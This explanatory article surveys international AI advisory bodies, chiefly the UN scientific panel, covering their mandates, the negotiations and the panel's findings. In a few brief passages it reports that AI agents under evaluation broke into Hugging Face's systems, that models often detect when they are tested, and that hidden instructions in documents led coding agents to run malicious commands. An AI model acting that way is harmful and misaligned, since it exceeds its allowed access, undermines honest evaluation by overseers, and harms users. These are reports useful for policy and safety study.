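# International scientific advisory bodies for AI

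## What do international advisory bodies on AI do?

International scientific advisory bodies on AI bring together experts or government offices from several countries to tell governments what researchers know about AI, or to help them find out. The four most important include the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), an expert review that grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The second is the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the UN advisory body), a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. It proposed a standing scientific panel and finished its work in September 2024. The UN General Assembly created such a panel, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel), in August 2025. The fourth is a network of AI institutes, which are government offices that evaluate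 advanced AI systems or support research on evaluating them. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) in December 2025.

### Five jobs

International advisory bodies on AI might do five jobs that people often conflate: assessing existing research, running evaluations, advising on policy, hosting talks between governments, and enforcing rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into eight functions, but it also separates scientific work from rule-making and enforcement.

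In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review existing research and set out what is known, what is disputed and what is not yet known. One example is the Safety Report, which has more than 30 writers and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers evidence published before December 2025 on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that handles many kinds of task.

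An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Running one requires access to the system, engineers and computing power. AI institutes do this work, and members of the Network have run some tests jointly. The Network also tries to make results from different testers comparable. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the Network's first guidance document for outside evaluators, which covers matters such as choosing a benchmark (a standardised test) and getting a model to show its full ability.

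Policy advice goes beyond describing the facts to recommending what governments should do. For example, the UN advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended that the UN create a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The panel that followed has a narrower task. The resolution that founded it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means the experts supply facts relevant to a decision but do not recommend what to decide. The distinction can be hard to draw. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that building national and regional AI safety institutes "may help to build capacity", which governments could fairly read as a suggestion.

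The same resolution set up the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet for talks for up to two days a year. The UN panel presents its report there. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Global Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. The resolution does not ask the Global Dialogue to negotiate a treaty.

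None of the four main bodies has enforcement powers like those of the European Commission, which can fine providers of general-purpose AI models for breaking the EU's AI Act. The General Assembly's resolution allows the UN panel to issue assessments, form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but gives it no right to inspect companies or demand their data. Dickinson's UN News article *AI explained* describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

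Some of the confusion comes from overlapping staff. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. The UK's AI Security Institute supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat. The UK also coordinates the Network, as the government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change within months, while studies of their effects take much longer. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may entrench rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected in the meantime.

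In 2025, for example, several AI companies tested new models before release, and the tests neither showed nor ruled out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. The companies released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. A government deciding at that moment whether to require safeguards by law would have had the same inconclusive results, and probably fewer of them.

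Better evidence was hard to get. A model may give expert-level laboratory instructions, but an attacker still needs materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to say how much these requirements still limit people. Testing is also awkward because an evaluator may have to prompt a model to do parts of the weapons work to learn whether it can.

Specialists disagreed about how to assess whether AI increases biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise threat models (accounts of the steps by which AI would lead to physical harm) and properly controlled experiments, and it warned against mandating assessments that lack rigour. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that developers' safety assessments rely too much on the idea that making weapons takes tacit knowledge,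 the hands-on skill that people cannot pick up from text, and so may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, though this bears on biology only by analogy. The two papers also differ in emphasis, since the 2024 paper is chiefly concerned that bad tests will lead to bad rules, while Brent and McKelvey are chiefly concerned that such tests will falsely reassure people.

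The UN panel puts more stress on delay in describing the dilemma, saying that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decision. It also considers the problem "serious but not insurmountable". One way to ease it is to pass rules that mainly produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to do so, through measures such as safety evaluations, published safety protocols, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. An advisory body can help more modestly, by getting findings to ministers sooner and saying plainly which questions are still open.

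### Why governments want a shared source

Few governments can review AI research and test models on their own. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cited a count by the UN's trade and development agency, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

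Companies hold most of the evidence. In 2025, private firms produced 91% of notable AI models. US institutions produced 59 such models, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. Although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

Outsiders cannot easily check those results by repeating the work. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Companies also keep internal systems more capable than anything on sale, and they rarely disclose their training data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can stop a model from acquiring knowledge of biological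 threats, but an auditor who knows nothing about the data cannot tell whether a developer did this.

A shared assessment means that nearly 200 governments don't each have to hire people to read the same papers. It also gives negotiators a common starting point. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the UN panel's co-chairs described their first report as a common baseline for all governments, not only those of the few countries where companies develop AI.

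A shared report can do much to make up for a shortage of staff to review AI research, but it does little to improve access to information that companies keep private. The UN panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it has little to work with where developers publish little. In 2023, Ho and colleagues warned that an international commission on advanced AI would struggle because scientists had done so little research on the subject. AI institutes can get closer access to AI systems, but most countries do not have one.

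### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

People who study scientific advice usually judge it by whether it is credible, legitimate and relevant, or "salient". The framework comes from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), in which David Cash and colleagues argued that science is more likely to influence action when the information has all three qualities at once. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists warn the public about eruptions, reports that the paper drew on more than 30 case studies. Researchers have since applied the framework well beyond sustainable development. For example, *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies it to health advice, with "quality" in place of credibility.

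A companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, gives the definitions:

- Credibility is whether the audience thinks the information meets scientific standards. Most officials cannot check the science, so they judge by proxy, looking at who took part and how the experts reviewed the work.
- Legitimacy is whether the audience thinks the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of its values, concerns and circumstances.
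- Relevance is whether the information bears on a choice the audience actually faces, and arrives while the choice is still open.

All three qualities depend on the audience's judgement, so readers in Nairobi can distrust a report that readers in London consider legitimate. Cash and colleagues also found that strength in two of the qualities does not make up for a serious lack of the third. Their example of failed relevance is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review written for the governments in the biodiversity treaty, which had little interest in the questions it covered and largely ignored it. To illustrate legitimacy, they cite the early years of the UN's climate panel, when participants from developing countries objected that it had too few scientists from the developing world.

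The qualities also conflict, as the UN panel's thematic briefs (short papers on one subject, issued between annual reports) show. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An annual report would have reached governments many months later. Instead, the panel released a brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. That brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was labelled an "advance unedited version".

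That speed made the brief relevant but put its credibility at some risk. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The climate panel, by contrast, takes six to seven years to complete an assessment cycle, which leaves time for extensive review. A brief can be correct despite lighter review, but officials judge credibility by indirect signs such as the review process, so a government or company that dislikes the conclusions can attack that process without answering the science.

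### The four main bodies compared

A body's mandate is its founders' written statement of its task and limits. The four mandates differ in the countries they involve and the subjects they cover. For example, China, which produced about a third of 2025's notable models, has two members on the UN panel and a nominee among the Safety Report's advisers, but it does not belong to the Network. The Safety Report narrowed its scope in its second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, which also covers opportunities and social effects.

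| | UN advisory body | UN panel | Safety Report | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | The UN Secretary-General, in October 2023 | The UN General Assembly, in August 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit, in November 2023 | Its member governments, in November 2024 |
| Who sits on it | 39 experts from government, business, universities and civil society | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity for three years; at most two share a nationality or an employer | A chair and more than 30 writers; over 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers | AI institutes or equivalent offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US |
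| What it produces | An interim report (2023) and a final report with recommendations (2024) | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs | A scientific assessment of general-purpose AI; editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Joint tests and shared guidance on how to evaluate AI systems |
| Whether it still exists | No; it finished in 2024 | Yes; the General Assembly may reconsider its terms in the session that opens in September 2027 | Yes | Yes, under a new name since December 2025 |
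| What it may not do | Bind anyone; it could only recommend | Prescribe policy, or deal with military AI | Recommend specific policies | Compel companies or governments to follow its guidance |

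## How did a temporary UN advisory body lead to a standing scientific panel?

When Guterres set up the UN advisory body in 2023, he asked it to consider what a new international agency for AI might do. Its members decided that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency, and made a scientific panel their first recommendation instead. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, spent several months of 2025 negotiating its terms, and appointed its first members in February 2026 over US objections.

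### The advisory body's members and consultations

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a plan for cooperation on digital technology. He appointed the members on 26 October 2023, initially for one year. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a Google executive.

Governments could nominate candidates, and anyone could answer a public call. The UN received more than 2,000 nominations, from which Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries. Donors paid for a small secretariat in the office of his technology envoy. Guterres therefore decided, without a vote by governments, who sat on the body and whether to extend it. For the UN panel, governments later gave both decisions to the General Assembly.

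The members published an interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after they started. They described the work that international bodies on AI should do but left open which institutions should do it. In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) listed five principles. Two of these were that everyone, including people in the global South, should be able to use AI tools, and that governance should rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. The report also set out seven functions, ranging from harmonising safety standards to developing binding rules on accountability. One was to regularly assess the state of AI and where it is heading, which is close to what the UN panel does now.

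The body took comments on the interim report until the end of March 2024. It received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 "deep dives" with over 500 experts, on subjects such as education, agriculture, and peace and security. It also surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries about the risks of AI. The survey shows what informed people worried about, but the sample was not representative because the organisers recruited through their own contacts. Half of the respondents were nationals of Western European and allied countries, and a fifth were American.

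*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, describes a "global governance deficit". Its main evidence is that 118 countries had joined none of seven AI governance initiatives, which included the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley summit's declaration. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US had joined all seven. The count excludes UN agreements and purely regional initiatives, so some of the 118 countries had taken part in AI talks elsewhere.

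### The seven recommendations

The report reflects a majority view, and no member had to endorse every point. It recommends that the UN create:

1. An international scientific panel to report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. A policy dialogue, held twice a year, where governments and others would compare their approaches and could share information about serious AI incidents.
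3. A standards exchange to keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, and to find gaps.
4. A capacity development network of training centres, which would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials and researchers.
5. A global fund to help countries that cannot afford computing power, data or testing tools. The members cited estimates of $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
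6. A data framework with common definitions and principles for AI training data, and model agreements for sharing it.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

The members did not recommend an agency with powers to monitor and enforce. They had found little interest among governments in "an expensive new organization", and they wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. They said an agency might still be justified later, for example by the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. They suggested that the scientific panel commission research on that question, which would also help governments judge whether they needed a stronger body.

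### The case for a scientific panel

The UN AI Advisory Body's first argument was that governments could not keep up with the amount of information about AI coming from researchers and companies. Officials struggled to tell hype from reality, which benefited the large AI companies at the expense of policymakers and the public. It said regular independent assessments would narrow the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows, and would spare countries from duplicating the work.

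The members also argued that when scientists in different countries rarely exchange information, their governments may mistrust and misjudge one another. They believed that the UN could offer researchers a "uniquely trusted 'safe harbour'" in which to compare notes. They gave little evidence that governments trust the UN this much, and the US government said plainly in 2026 that it did not.

The members also worried about who pays for research. Basic AI research has moved into private companies, partly because computing power is so expensive, and financial interests may influence which questions researchers study. The members hoped that a panel would encourage more research in public institutions, but a panel with no grants to give could probably do little beyond pointing out which questions need work.

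Finally, the members argued from history that governments need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they can agree on a response, and they cited the UN's climate panel as the model. Another of their examples, the Financial Action Task Force, fits this argument less well. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it produced widely accepted rules without a comparable scientific panel, although money laundering raises fewer scientific questions than climate change or AI.

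The members proposed a panel of 30 to 50 unpaid experts from many disciplines, who would meet mostly online and perhaps twice a year in person. The experts would reach their conclusions independently and would not necessarily do their own research. The panel would build on existing work, including the UK-commissioned scientific report on advanced AI that became the Safety Report. A steering committee would draw up the panel's research agenda, oversee its resources and review its output.

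### The Global Digital Compact

On 22 September 2024, at a UN summit in New York, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they decided to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance.

The advisory body had released its final report only three days earlier, on 19 September (*UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals*, 2024). Leila Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the body's recommendation. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) says more cautiously that the recommendations provided "inspiration". The OECD's wording is easier to defend,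 since nearly 200 governments could not have negotiated the compact in three days. The body probably influenced them earlier, through its interim report and its briefings to governments in January, March and April 2024.

The compact left the panel's terms for the General Assembly to settle. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the panel and the dialogue, two of the seven things the advisory body had recommended. It also cut the dialogue from two meetings a year to one, and its list of topics does not include AI incidents.

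The resolution sets up none of the other five proposals, though some of their aims survive in weaker form. Instead of creating a capacity development network, it encourages UN agencies to offer countries tailored help. It invites donations to support the panel and the dialogue, including travel for people from developing countries, but not to buy computing power. The Global Dialogue will discuss open data and how to make countries' approaches to governing AI compatible, but the resolution creates no data framework or standards exchange. It also creates no AI office, and instead asks the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates". The UN could still pursue the same ideas by other routes.

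### The dispute over governments' role

The hardest question in the negotiations was how much say governments should have over the panel. According to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a limited link through which governments could give the panel guidance on administration and governance, and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

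Both sides could cite the climate panel in support. Governments help choose the panel's questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments that have taken part find it harder to dismiss the findings later. But the process takes years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. In Cash and colleagues' terms, developing countries were mainly concerned with legitimacy and richer countries with credibility.

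Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this account comes from one side, but it is consistent with what diplomats said in public when the Assembly adopted the resolution. According to the UN record of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, said that the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" and that nobody should take this as giving up its priorities. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, said that the EU had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence.

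The richer countries largely got their way on the panel's reports, which no government reviews or approves. Developing countries gained more on membership and access. The Assembly appoints the members, one of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country, and the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The co-chairs also meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views, though the panel does not have to act on them.

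The two sides agreed more easily on limiting outside influence over the panel. Both wanted to protect the experts from technology companies, and the resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Both were also wary of UN agencies, which compete for a shrinking pool of donor money and lobby governments to expand their mandates. The negotiators therefore barred UN employees from membership and limited the UN's role to administrative and logistical support. They also chose to draw secretariat staff from across the UN system rather than hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

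Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a text, Resolution 79/325, that Oweke calls "vague". It does not specify who should write the AI panel's rules, or how. For the climate panel, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on matters such as conflicts of interest and the approval of reports.

Successive drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution became more precise about military AI. In an early draft from June 2025, the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in the description of the compact. The next version excluded military uses of AI from the resolution itself. By 17 July, negotiators had extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and that wording remained in the final text. The panel therefore cannot choose to assess autonomous weapons, which the advisory body had raised in its final report.

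### The proposal and the resolution compared

| | The advisory body's proposal (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 30–50 members | 40 members |
| Choosing members | A mix of government nominations and self-nominations, as for the advisory body | An open call; the Secretary-General recommends a list and the General Assembly appoints |
| Duration | 3–5 years at first; the Secretary-General reviews any extension | Three-year terms for members; the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms |
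| Reports | An annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports on new risks or gaps in governance | An annual summary report, and thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary |
| Leadership | A steering committee | Two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, whom the members elect |
| Staff | A new AI office, with help from UN agencies | Existing UN staff |
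| Military AI | No stated exclusion for the panel | Excluded |

The panel kept roughly its proposed size and its annual report, but power over it moved from the Secretary-General towards the General Assembly. The proposal had also included quarterly digests on areas such as health care, energy and farming, aimed largely at developing countries' needs. These were dropped, though the panel can still choose to cover the same subjects in thematic briefs.

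The advisory body also wanted the panel to report on "significant gaps in the governance landscape", a task that comes close to recommending new rules. The resolution omits this task and requires the annual report to be non-prescriptive, which leaves the experts less room to comment on policy.

### Choosing the 40 members

Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates, or about 65 for each place. Representatives of the EU and Spain gave the number as 2,700. The International Telecommunication Union (the UN's agency for communications technology), the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Guterres announced the list of selected candidates on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

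According to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), nearly half of the members come from developing regions, which diplomats and other participants welcomed at a meeting that week. Euronews (2026) counted 12 Europeans, including one member each from Russia and Turkey. Most of the 40 members are AI specialists, but the panel also includes Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) identified the two Americans as Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing.

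### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly considered the list on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. China, Russia and US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission to the UN, explained the US position before the vote. In the transcript, the UN's *General Assembly* (2026), she called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She said the United States would not cede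 authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, but would work with "like-minded nations" and export American AI to countries that share its values.

Her objection to regulation applies better to the Global Dialogue than to the panel, which makes no rules. In 2027, the Dialogue's co-chairs are due to hold talks between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. A government that opposes any UN role in this field could see those talks as a first step towards rules.

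Lovelace also criticized the selection process, saying that it had happened behind closed doors, with too little time for governments to find candidates and too little consultation with them or with UN agencies. Her claim about agencies is hard to reconcile with the review by two UN agencies and a UN office. She had a stronger case on haste, because governments had only eight days between the announcement of the names and the vote.

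The supporters had different reasons for voting yes. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, said these countries needed impartial scientific guidance to manage risks and design their own policies, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the UN (2026) summary of the meeting. The EU praised the list's regional and gender balance and called on the members to protect their independence. Britain's representative said the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust, and urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Spain's representative, speaking also for Costa Rica, argued that no state alone could build the necessary rules for AI.

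Ukraine joined the EU's statement welcoming the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov alone, and it abstained.

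## How does the UN scientific panel work, and what has it found?

The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026, a month after the General Assembly appointed them, and had a report ready by 1 July. Their *Preliminary Report* concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. It also finds that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models, and that the benefits of AI depend on skills and institutions that many countries lack. The members drew on existing research, and parts of the report show that they worked quickly.

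### The mandate, clause by clause

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. If nobody has studied a question, the members can only point that out.

Besides its annual summary report, the panel may issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", so its members choose the subjects and timing, though governments can make suggestions. When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, the EU proposed nine subjects, including cybersecurity, labour markets and the effects of AI on children, according to the UN transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

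The annual report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the launch, a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute our ability" to provide evidence. Another reporter objected that climate scientists had once confined themselves to describing the problem, and that this hadn't worked. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and that governments can debate policy in the Global Dialogue. He added that he and his co-chair, Ressa, do take part in policy discussions outside the panel.

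The members did not follow the rule strictly. The UN panel calls a move from moderating content to regulating the design of systems the "most urgent governance shift required". It also writes that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for talks between governments, developers and scientists. As a UN body, the panel has an interest in that last conclusion. The rule seems to stop the panel from choosing between detailed policies, but not from telling governments that they should act. Some governments wanted more than this, and in June the developing countries' bloc asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations".

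Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each has the legal status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, though many also work for technology companies or research institutes. Members must keep their conflict-of-interest disclosures up to date, and they had to commit to attending meetings, drafting and reviewing. No more than two members may have the same nationality. The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

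The resolution does not mention reappointment, resignation or dismissal. The first terms run until early 2029.

### What the military exclusion removes

The resolution sets the limit to non-military subjects in its preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that contain the Assembly's decisions, but the UN panel treats it as binding. Its members left out military uses of AI and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decisions. They also decided that their mandate excludes the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain.

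That leaves them free to study misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, which they list among the questions that need more research. They appear to be barred from studying a government's own weapons programme.

The line is hard to draw scientifically. A study of whether a model gives usable laboratory instructions is relevant to both a lone attacker and a state laboratory, although the laboratory probably needs the help less. The exclusion therefore removes more of the analysis of who might use AI than of the evidence about what it can do. For example, the panel could not easily assess whether AI helps a government run a secret weapons programme, or makes it harder for other governments to detect one.

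Cybersecurity raises the same difficulty. The panel discusses AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure at some length, although armed forces and intelligence agencies carry out such attacks too. At the launch, Bengio named military power as one thing that could become "a tool of domination" if AI keeps improving quickly and the gap between countries grows, but the panel cannot assess that possibility.

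### Writing a report in three months

The members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs. According to Bengio in the United Nations transcript of the June briefing, the panel then split into seven working groups, one for each subject area, and members ranked the groups they wanted to join. Anyone could read any group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule, and the whole panel met online every week.

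In April the members met for three days in Madrid, where they discussed the report's structure and scope and set up a small editorial group to make urgent decisions. In all, they held more than 60 online meetings. Ressa said the writing took about a month and a half.

The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told governments that it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. That is plausible for the alarming claims, but a broad consensus can also let a weak claim through if the members who doubt it decide it isn't worth arguing about. The report contains no confidence ratings and records no dissents, so readers can't tell which findings all 40 members support and which ones several of them doubted. In June the EU had asked how the panel would settle scientific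 disagreements and reflect them in the report.

There is no sign that outside experts reviewed the text before publication. The panel describes only its own meetings and presents wider consultation as a later step. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult people outside it. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, called the report's findings on the AI divide "independently verified". That overstates what the panel did, since its members reviewed other people's research and did not repeat it.

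An outside reviewer might have caught some slips:

- The executive summary credits automated chemistry laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. The main text reports a tenfold increase in data throughput, and a laboratory can collect data ten times faster without discovering materials ten times faster.
- According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the main text the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States.
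- The economics chapter gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity by 2030, while a footnote describes the same 1.2% as productivity growth overall.

None of this overturns the report's main conclusions, but many officials will read only the summary. The UN published the summary in six languages and the full report in English and French.

### Findings on capabilities and benefits

Models' scores on difficult tests have risen steeply. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a leaderboard run by the company Scale AI for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models. The top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Epoch AI, a research group, recorded a rise from 36% in 2023 to about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19%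 in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel's data end in May. Benjamin Todd noted in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026) that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September.

The panel warns that such scores can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models often detect when someone is testing them. Performance also varies with task length. Wijk and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) beat human researchers at AI engineering tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel considers this result a minimum, because models have improved since.

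In science, health, education and farming, the panel found the clearest gains from systems built for one task and deployed in places with the staff and infrastructure to use them. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied the system's performance there. The screening helped patients because an existing care network could provide follow-up treatment.

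A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) shows how much an AI tool's design can affect learning. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye to practise mathematics with a standard chatbot, with an AI tutor that gave hints, or without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. However, students who had relied on the chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, a harm that the tutor reduced.

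Some of the evidence on health is much weaker. The panel reports that an AI assistant in one country's national health app reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign product. The panel's source is a trade-press article about an assistant from SberHealth, a Russian company.

### Findings on the economy and security

Early studies of AI and employment have reached different results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a relative decline of about 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The UN panel takes the contrast as evidence that institutions shape AI's effect on jobs. That may be right, but the US figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so part of the difference could come from what the researchers measured.

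Forecasts of growth differ even more. Acemoglu (2025) expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs (2023) projected a 7% rise in global GDP over a decade. Korinek and Suh (2024) modelled a scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold and wages collapse. These numbers measure different things under different assumptions, so a government cannot simply average them. The panel considers the distribution of the gains the main unresolved question. Citing data from Pilz and colleagues, it notes that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%.

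The findings on cybersecurity are more concrete. Liu and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and in up to 84% of attempts the agents ran the malicious commands. AI also helps defenders. Mozilla engineers used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to look for flaws in the Firefox browser, and Grinstead, Holler and Braun (2026) reported that Firefox received 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The same ability would help attackers if they found the flaws first.

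Environmental effects belong to the same domain, but the panel gives no comparable figure for them. It says AI's use of energy, water and minerals is growing and that there is no standard way to measure it.

### Findings on rights, culture and governance

AI can make political arguments more persuasive, though not necessarily more accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that post-training, a later stage of training that adjusts how a model responds, could increase its persuasiveness by up to 51%. Changing the model's instructions could add 27%. In related research that the UN panel cites, raters judged 15% to 40% of claims from models optimised for persuasion to be probable misinformation, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

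Experiments cannot show how often this changes an election. Recorded Future, a security company, counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, but the count does not show how many voters believed them. States can also influence models indirectly. In a study of 37 countries, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably.

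The working group on culture and child safety reported some of the most serious harms. UNICEF researchers Johnson, Winther and Bhargava (2026) estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The panel also cites research that found chatbots gave harmful responses in 9% of interactions when people used them for mental health.

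AI works poorly in most languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers optimise models for a small fraction of them. Occhini and colleagues (2026), including panel member Anna Korhonen, estimate that over 1,000 languages have enough speakers, data and infrastructure that AI systems could include them properly. The consequences of poor performance can be dangerous. Nigatu and colleagues (2025) tested machine translation for health care in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and found that it had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

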